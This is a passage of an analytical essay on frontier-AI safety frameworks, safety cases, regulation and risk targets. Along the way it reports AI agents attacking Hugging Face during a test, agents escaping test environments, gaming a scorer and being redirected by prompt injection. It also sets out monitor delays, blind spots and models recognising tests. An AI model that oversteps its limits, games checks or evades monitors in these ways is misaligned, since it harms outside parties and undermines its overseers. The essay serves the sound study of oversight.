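*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the framework with the same limits, called those limits nearly meaningless as evidence of safety and criticized xAI for not saying whether it met the one on restricted queries. xAI had dismissed the MASK results for its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, as no serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The written limit had no exception for coding models, and a limit does little to constrain a developer that can set it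 aside after seeing the result.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026), published in April, shows how much the two limits left out. The model complied with almost no harmful requests in ordinary chat, and with only 1 to 2 per cent when users tried jailbreaks. But it had a violation rate of 30 per cent on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and attackers redirected it in 33 per cent of cases on AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection. Neither of xAI's limits applied to these tests.

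The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 no longer includes either number. In it, xAI (2026) promises to apply "acceptance criteria" with a margin of security, and to reach an overall judgement based on all the evidence. Two sentences on how it decides whether to accept the remaining risk are identical to sentences in OpenAI's governance framework. One of them mentions risk tiers, but xAI, unlike OpenAI, doesn't list any.

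xAI's new framework is broader than the old one. It covers four hazards, requires a full assessment at least once a year, and lists events that may call for another evaluation, such as a serious incident or an updated model. However, its criteria are unpublished, so nobody outside the company can check whether xAI meets them, as an outsider could in principle have done with the old limits.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

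Thresholds specify when a developer needs stronger safeguards, but not how to show that those safeguards are strong enough. In 2024, two groups of researchers proposed that developers use safety cases to show this.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

- Inability: the system isn't capable of causing the harm.
- Control: the system could cause the harm, but other measures would stop it.
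- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the harm, but there is good reason to believe that it won't.
- Deference: AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the system to be safe.

Alignment training supports an argument from trustworthiness, and classifiers and monitoring support an argument from control. The argument from inability, that a model can't cause serious harm, is the simplest, but developers can no longer make it once their models become capable enough. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, so it needed to argue from trustworthiness or control.

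In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) want developers to be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. They take "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide which risks are unacceptable.

#### Starting too late

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the method. In engineering, work on a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. In most of the AI literature, the safety case concerns a finished model, and the argument is essentially that the developer looked for problems and found none.

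They compare AI models with aircraft engines. An engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not merely because it survived its tests. Firing birds into an engine is one step in the argument that it is safe. For an AI model, the earlier steps could include how the developer filtered the training data and whether managers considered the risk that a new design would produce less readable reasoning.

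Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how AI researchers construct arguments. One published template uses evidence to directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without arguing why the evidence is sufficient. They disagree with a suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think a safe organisation matters more as systems become more capable and harder to understand.

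The criticism is fair, but better records of the design would help less with a language model than with an engine. An engineer can often calculate how a thicker blade changes the chance of a fracture. Nobody can yet calculate how a change to the training data alters a model's behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, so the developer has to test the finished model anyway. The earlier steps would still show whether the developer had noticed a problem and how it responded. They would also make it harder for the developer to write the argument only after deciding to release the model.

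Others doubt that safety cases are useful at all. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has argued that they make people reason worse, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a good safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

#### How confident could anyone be?

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put a number on confidence in a safety case. They took a small part of an argument that a model can't help with serious cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3 per cent confident in each component. Two methods of combining the doubts give almost the same result:

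0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952

1 − (7 × 0.007) = 0.951

The first formula multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that the components are independent. The second adds up the doubts about each component. If each component were 95 per cent certain, the first formula would give about 70 per cent confidence in the conclusion and the second would give 65. A complete safety case with 70 such components would need about 99.93 per cent confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues think such confidence would be very hard to reach, especially where a component depends on a prediction. They add that using several different arguments for the same claim could make it easier.

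Even 95 per cent confidence may not be enough for a severe hazard. Suppose a safety case concludes that a disaster will happen no more than once in 1,000 years, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the disaster would happen once in ten years. The expected frequency is then:

(0.95 × 0.001) + (0.05 × 0.1) ≈ 0.006 per year

That is about six times the frequency in the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

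Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method to estimate confidence in individual components. In this method, experts make forecasts and revise them after seeing each other's reasoning. The adaptation uses language models as the experts, which makes the process easier to repeat. But models trained on similar data may overlook the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

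Standards such as DO-178C help aircraft developers judge when they have done enough by prescribing how much assurance each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so its developers have to make that judgment themselves.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases that cover training, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities bring unexpected behaviour, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

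The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the review process. The team responsible for a training run writes a safety case, then someone else looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, to which the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is personally accountable for the safety case, and OpenAI takes this into account in performance reviews.

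Some of the technical measures would correct weaknesses in OpenAI's earlier practice. In August, the company expected staff to pause an agent if they couldn't clear a serious alert within 30 minutes. Under the new guidelines, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, so the pause no longer depends on someone being there to trigger it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI wants to store agents' records where nobody can alter them. The company also wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set limits that would block a run.

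The guidelines answer part of Feakins and colleagues' criticism by moving the argument into training. But they don't cover deployment, and the only training they cover is reinforcement learning, which comes after a model has acquired most of its knowledge. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release. OpenAI no longer gives its models live internet access during training, and it has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the isolated environment. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

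OpenAI's November pilot for outside assessors includes METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. A six-person Apollo team will spend four months examining four claims, including that training didn't reward models for subverting their developer and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

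The table compares these measures with the eight requirements for a safety function.

| Requirement | What OpenAI has adopted or proposed | What an engineer would still want |
|---|---|---|
| Specified safety function | Named hazards and a deadline for answering priority alerts | A trigger, an action and a time limit for each hazard |
| Target | Capability tiers and "acceptable" risk | A tolerable failure probability |
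| Evidence under operating conditions | Limits on how often a model may recognise a test | Evidence that conduct in tests matches conduct in use |
| Understood failure modes | Experiments to trace serious misconduct to its causes in training | A search for failures that nobody has yet seen |
| Independent protections | Four layers of protection | An estimate of how often the layers fail together |
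| Control of changes | A plan to pause affected runs if a new weakness undermines the safety case | A rule for which tests to repeat on each version |
| Tests for hidden failures | Continual attempts to break out of the isolated environment | Published results, and similar tests of the monitors |
| Independent assessment | A dissent report, vetoes and four outside assessors | An assessor that the company doesn't choose |

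OpenAI has done some work on all eight. It has made the least progress on setting a target, and without a target it can't say how good the evidence for the other seven needs to be.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Under the code, they write a safety framework and choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. They also have independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

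*Safety Security Framework*, a template for following the code, includes an example of an unacceptable risk: a model that can carry out cyberattacks as sophisticated as a nation state's, at no greater cost than hiring people. The code doesn't prescribe this wording, and the template states that developers can change it. Medical device makers also set their own criteria under ISO 14971, but a regulator or another outside body must clear most higher-risk devices before sale. The AI Act doesn't require approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model.

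California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They also have to publish summaries of their risk assessments, say how far outside evaluators took part, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The act doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

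This definition states how severe the harm must be, but not how often it may happen. An engineering target states both. For aircraft, the FAA allows a failure condition that would kill two or more people to occur about once in a billion flight hours. Because California's definition sets no such limit, one developer could accept a catastrophe once in 100 years and another once in a million years, and both could comply, provided they followed their own frameworks.

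New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its duties are similar, but developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The act doesn't set a failure rate either.

The White House accord of September 2026 goes further on outside checks, but has no legal force. Six companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). OpenAI says its four assessors are part of how it is fulfilling the accord. Auditors usually check a company against a standard, but the companies don't yet have a common one.

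### A common standard

According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI wants international standards to define what counts as high-quality evidence and how rigorous safeguards must be. Such definitions could do for AI what the tables of techniques in IEC 61508-3 do for industrial software.

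At the start of December 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each agreed capability limit. For the first limit, the test would focus on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

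## Is the engineering benchmark the right one for AI?

Anyone who writes a common standard for AI will have to decide how much of safety engineering to copy. Some critics think its targets are too strict for a product whose mistakes are mostly harmless, while others think they are far too lax for a technology that might kill everyone. Some safety engineers also distrust failure rates in their own field.

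### Harmless errors and human errors

In most fields of AI, as Navaie observes, researchers might consider a success rate of 99.9 per cent excellent. An argument for judging AI by that gentler standard goes like this:

1. Most of a model's errors, such as a wrong date, do little harm.
2. Making errors rarer takes time and money, and people go without a useful product in the meantime.
3. The people who would otherwise do the work also make mistakes.
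4. A developer should therefore have to show only that a model does no worse than a person.

Safety engineers set targets for each hazard according to its severity, so they already agree that harmless errors don't need a strict target. *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) explains that a safety integrity level (SIL) under IEC 61508 applies only to dangerous failures. A builder who applies it to every failure will spend more than necessary.

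The harm caused by delay is a better argument. Suppose a medical chatbot prevents 50 deaths a year and causes two. Withholding it for a year to fix the fault would result in 48 more deaths. By avoiding the two deaths a year, the improved version would take 24 years to make up for them. The medical device standards allow for this by weighing risk against benefit. But the argument is weaker when the people at risk don't share the benefit. For example, Hugging Face gained nothing from the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it.

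Comparing a model with a person doesn't remove the need for other protections either. Process engineers assume that people fail, and typically credit an operator's response to an alarm with stopping about nine accidents in ten. A model that did as well as the operator should get the same credit, and the plant would still need all its other protections.

People and a model with the same average error rate can also pose different risks. If both make one serious error in 10,000 tasks, a million tasks a day will produce about 100 serious errors in either case. But people's mistakes tend to vary and to happen at different times, while thousands of copies of a model can make the same mistake on the same day.

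### Accidents in which every part works

Leveson argues that failure rates are the wrong measure of safety because accidents in complex systems often come from interactions between components that all meet their specifications, as in the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. A component's failure rate counts only departures from its specification, so a system can meet all its failure-rate targets and still have accidents.

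She treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers write down the constraints the system must satisfy, then look for ways a command could violate them. A necessary command might be missing, a command might be harmful, or the right command might come at the wrong time or last for the wrong length of time.

Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI looked for problems of this kind in a generic AI developer that they pieced together from public documents. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes several of their findings, published in June:

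- OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic, but its reviews arrived about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, a risk score could arrive after staff had already accepted the agent's code.
- When a developer switches to a new model, the monitor goes on judging it by the old model's behaviour until someone updates the rules.
- An agent submits its code with its own explanation, which reviewers tend to accept.
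- Code and tests written by agents accumulate, and both agents and reviewers use them as a guide to what is normal. An agent's blind spot can therefore end up in the tests that should reveal it.

Suppose a reviewer takes 10 minutes to approve a change and the monitor takes 30 minutes to assess it. Both meet their specifications, but every harmful change the reviewer misses goes live before the monitor's warning arrives.

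A defender of failure rates can reply that engineers should measure the complete safety function. By that measure, the monitor in this example has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1, which makes the problem obvious. The reply works less well for the blind spot that gradually enters the tests, because no single event places a demand on a safety function. Engineers have to discover such a hazard before they can set a target for it. Leveson's methods help with that discovery, but a regulator can't use them to decide what frequency of accidents is low enough. An AI developer therefore needs both Leveson's methods and failure-rate targets.

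### Redmill's warnings about SILs

Redmill, a safety consultant, considers the SIL a useful tool that people often misuse. Drawing on Hamilton and Rees, he describes one mistake as arguing that a system has reached a given level because its builders followed the process for that level. The process produces evidence and raises confidence, but it usually can't show that the software meets the target. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a completed list of evaluations as proof of safety.

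Calling a product "a SIL 3 pump" is another mistake. A "SIL 2 classifier" would be just as misleading, because the same classifier could guard a homework helper and a virologist's research assistant, which receive different requests and could cause different harms.

Redmill had also heard someone claim that under IEC 61508, two SIL 2s make a SIL 3. That standard didn't allow designers to combine components in this way. One British defence standard did, but only under strict rules about independence. AI developers who add up layers of protection could easily make a similar error.

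It is easy to confuse an hourly failure rate with a probability of failure per demand, and Redmill does so in his own worked example. He imagines equipment that fails dangerously 0.01 times an hour and a tolerable rate of one in a billion an hour. Dividing the second by the first gives 10⁻⁷, which he treats as the permitted hourly failure rate of a protection system, in SIL 2. But this ratio is a probability of failure per demand. With a demand every 100 hours, a protection system that broke down once in ten million hours would usually stay broken until the next demand, so accidents would happen about once in ten million hours. That is 100 times the tolerable rate, and staff would have to test and repair the system about every two hours to bring it down to the target.

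A low failure rate may also be the wrong goal. Redmill describes an air traffic control system that crashed during routine testing after a momentary loss of power. It took about an hour to restart, and meanwhile controllers and pilots had only an antiquated radio system. Rapid recovery would have mattered more than a slightly lower chance of crashing. For a classifier, the equivalent might be quickly closing a newly published bypass.

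The targets rest on judgement. Aviation's one-in-a-billion target came from a rough division of a risk budget, and nobody has verified by testing that a flight program meets it. Redmill says much the same of the hourly failure rates in IEC 61508. Nobody can show that software achieves them, so the standard uses them to set how rigorous development must be. It may seem unfair to hold AI developers to targets that aircraft makers can't show they meet.

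But aircraft makers have decades of good results from their development process, and AI developers don't have a comparable record. On the other hand, Redmill thought that testing software to high confidence would take impracticably long, but such testing is now practical for some AI safeguards when the reliability target is moderate.

Redmill concludes that engineers could manage without SILs by stating the required failure rate directly. AI developers could do the same. A statement such as "fewer than one in 1,000 requests for help with nerve agents gets a useful answer" is more informative than a SIL and easier to challenge.

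### A system without a fixed environment

Navaie argues that the possible inputs and outputs of a capable general-purpose model are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can cover them. Testing therefore cannot establish an overall failure probability for such a model.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same difficulty from the engineer's side. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and it assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. The developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know what other companies will build with it, so those companies have to identify the hazards. They may know their own customers well, but they have little information about how the model works.

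Long (2026), a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, makes a more fundamental objection in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. He explains that engineers start by drawing a boundary around the system. If they draw it too narrowly, they overlook risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. They then define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the safety claim should hold, and usually concentrate on intended use rather than deliberate attacks.

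Long argues that applying these methods to advanced AI quickly leads to unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, a field that studies what it means for something to be an agent, with goals and beliefs. On this view, engineers can't apply their methods first and leave the theory for later.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows why the boundary is hard to draw. Cooperation between agents did much to make the attack possible, and an engineer who drew the boundary around one agent in its test environment would have missed it. To include all the agents, the engineer would have had to predict that they would cooperate.

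Safety engineers generally respond to this kind of uncertainty by narrowing the claim until they can support it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend defining regions of operation in which the system stays safe and using separate guards to keep it within them. In a nuclear plant, for example, a protection system can enforce limits on pressure, temperature and flow without sensing the state of the core in detail.

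A hospital could do something similar with a general-purpose model that books appointments. If the model could change only the appointment calendar, staff could list most of the ways it might harm a patient and count how often each situation arose. They could then set a target for each hazard and test whether the model met it, without knowing how the model would behave on chemistry or programming tasks.

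A developer can also narrow the claim to one hazard while leaving the model open to all users. For example, the developer could estimate how often people ask for help with biological weapons by examining a random sample of conversations. If it found five such requests in 100,000 conversations, the estimated rate would be about 50 per million, with a 95 per cent interval from 16 to 117. Some requests would be too well disguised to detect, and the rate could change after the release of a new model. Still, Navaie's complaint that alignment lacks base rates applies less to common kinds of misuse than to events that have never happened.

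Navaie compares AI assurance with clinical trials, which can't include every kind of patient but still make claims about a treatment easier to check. The comparison also supports keeping claims about AI narrow, because a trial in adults with one disease doesn't show that a drug is safe for children.

The drawback of narrowing is that the hospital's safety case doesn't cover other uses of the model, and developers sell general-purpose models largely because customers can use them for almost anything. The lack of a fixed environment therefore rules out a single failure rate for the whole model, but not one for a well-defined function.

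### Too lax for extinction?

The former ExxonMobil engineer whose essay MIRI published thinks that AI developers fall far short of industrial standards. He starts from the principle that the worse an outcome is, the lower its acceptable probability. Advanced AI could cause human extinction, the worst outcome on any scale, and experts consider this far more likely than a mature industry would tolerate. He concludes that companies should not build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely.

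He gives very approximate figures for comparison. Well-run American oil companies routinely accept up to about a one in 10,000 chance per year that a single source of risk will kill one person. NASA accepts a one in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, but astronauts know the danger and choose to go.

For AI, he uses a 2023 survey in which the median expert put the chance of extinction at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. He contrasts this with the limit set by Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb. Some scientists had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance of that was higher than three in a million. The survey's estimates are about 17,000 and 33,000 times higher than Compton's limit.

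The engineer acknowledges that this comparison is loose. The survey covers the whole field, not one project in one year, and the comparison leaves out both the benefits of AI and the lives of future generations. He also mentions that the physicists understood the relevant laws and could calculate whether ignition was possible, while nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI.

Even Compton's limit looks lenient compared with the refinery's. In a population of about eight billion, a three in a million chance of extinction amounts to 24,000 expected deaths. Scaling the refinery's limit to eight billion deaths would give a tolerable frequency of about once in 80 trillion years. No test or operating record could show that a system meets that limit. A numerical target for this hazard would therefore amount to a ban unless engineers could show by some other means that the disaster was impossible.

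Some later estimates are higher than the survey's. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes people will do better than that. A takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he was speaking for himself.

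#### Machines that look for gaps

Engineers who set plant tolerances also assume that a valve won't try to defeat its own inspection, but an AI system might, as Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They warn that protection against 99 per cent of possible attacks could stop only 1 per cent of actual ones if the attacker is good at finding the gap. A developer could then measure a low failure rate on a random sample of attacks and still have almost no protection against actual ones.

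It isn't clear that AI systems will usually fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. A paper that Anthropic researchers presented in April 2026 predicts failures more like industrial accidents. The researchers gave models the same problems many times and found that errors became more scattered as the tasks got harder.

This distinction affects which protections work. A majority vote among several copies of a model would remove many scattered errors, but not an error that every copy makes.

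Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but does not accept the conclusion that organisations should concentrate on preventing accidents. The researchers needed tasks with known correct answers, and much real work has none. The July attack also counts against relying on that conclusion, since hundreds of agents all worked to understand the scorer. Until the question is settled, developers have reason to plan for both kinds of failure.

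### Putting a number on the remaining risk

Engineers use the term "residual risk" for the risk that remains after all protections are in place. The MIRI essay objects that no major AI developer had published anything like a concrete estimate of it. Collman and colleagues also criticize five frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, for not stating how much residual risk the company would accept.

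Both complaints predate the companies' 2026 documents, so they may no longer hold for every developer. But the criticism about acceptable risk still applies to OpenAI, whose governance framework gives no acceptable probability, and to xAI, which has dropped its two numerical limits.

Other critics think estimates of extinction risk do more harm than good. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is by two writers who have spent much of their careers studying claims of environmental catastrophe and who disclaim expertise in AI. They argue that seemingly precise figures can hide weak assumptions, and that analysts should examine how a disaster could happen. They also think extinction is the wrong threshold. A study by the research organisation RAND ruled out nuclear war as a cause of extinction because there are too few warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people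 or more.

They add that every high-profile incident occurred in tests of models' limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. That may reassure ordinary users, but not the outsiders whose systems the agents attacked.

The survey figure has weaknesses of its own. Changing the wording doubled the median, and nobody can check the forecasters' record on an event that has never happened. The figure also doesn't help an engineer decide which protection to improve.

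Collman and colleagues want developers to publish a figure even if it is a guess, and to revise it as they learn more. Their reply to the objection that people would dispute any number is that such dispute is largely the purpose of publishing one. They cite NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the risk levels that would stop a mission.

A rough estimate of risk can be enough for a decision when it is far from the limit. Someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the survey's lower figure is right, and otherwise assumes no risk, would estimate the risk at 0.05 per cent, which is still about 170 times Compton's limit. But the same arithmetic could make almost any imagined disaster look intolerable, so the 1 per cent needs supporting evidence.

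Nuclear analysts deal with this by breaking an accident into steps. For AI, the steps might be these: an agent escapes its test environment, staff fail to notice in time, the agent gains lasting control of outside computers, and people can't regain control. Developers have some data on the first two, including from the escapes of 2026. Their estimates for the last two would be mostly judgement, but outsiders could see which numbers came from data and which were guesses.
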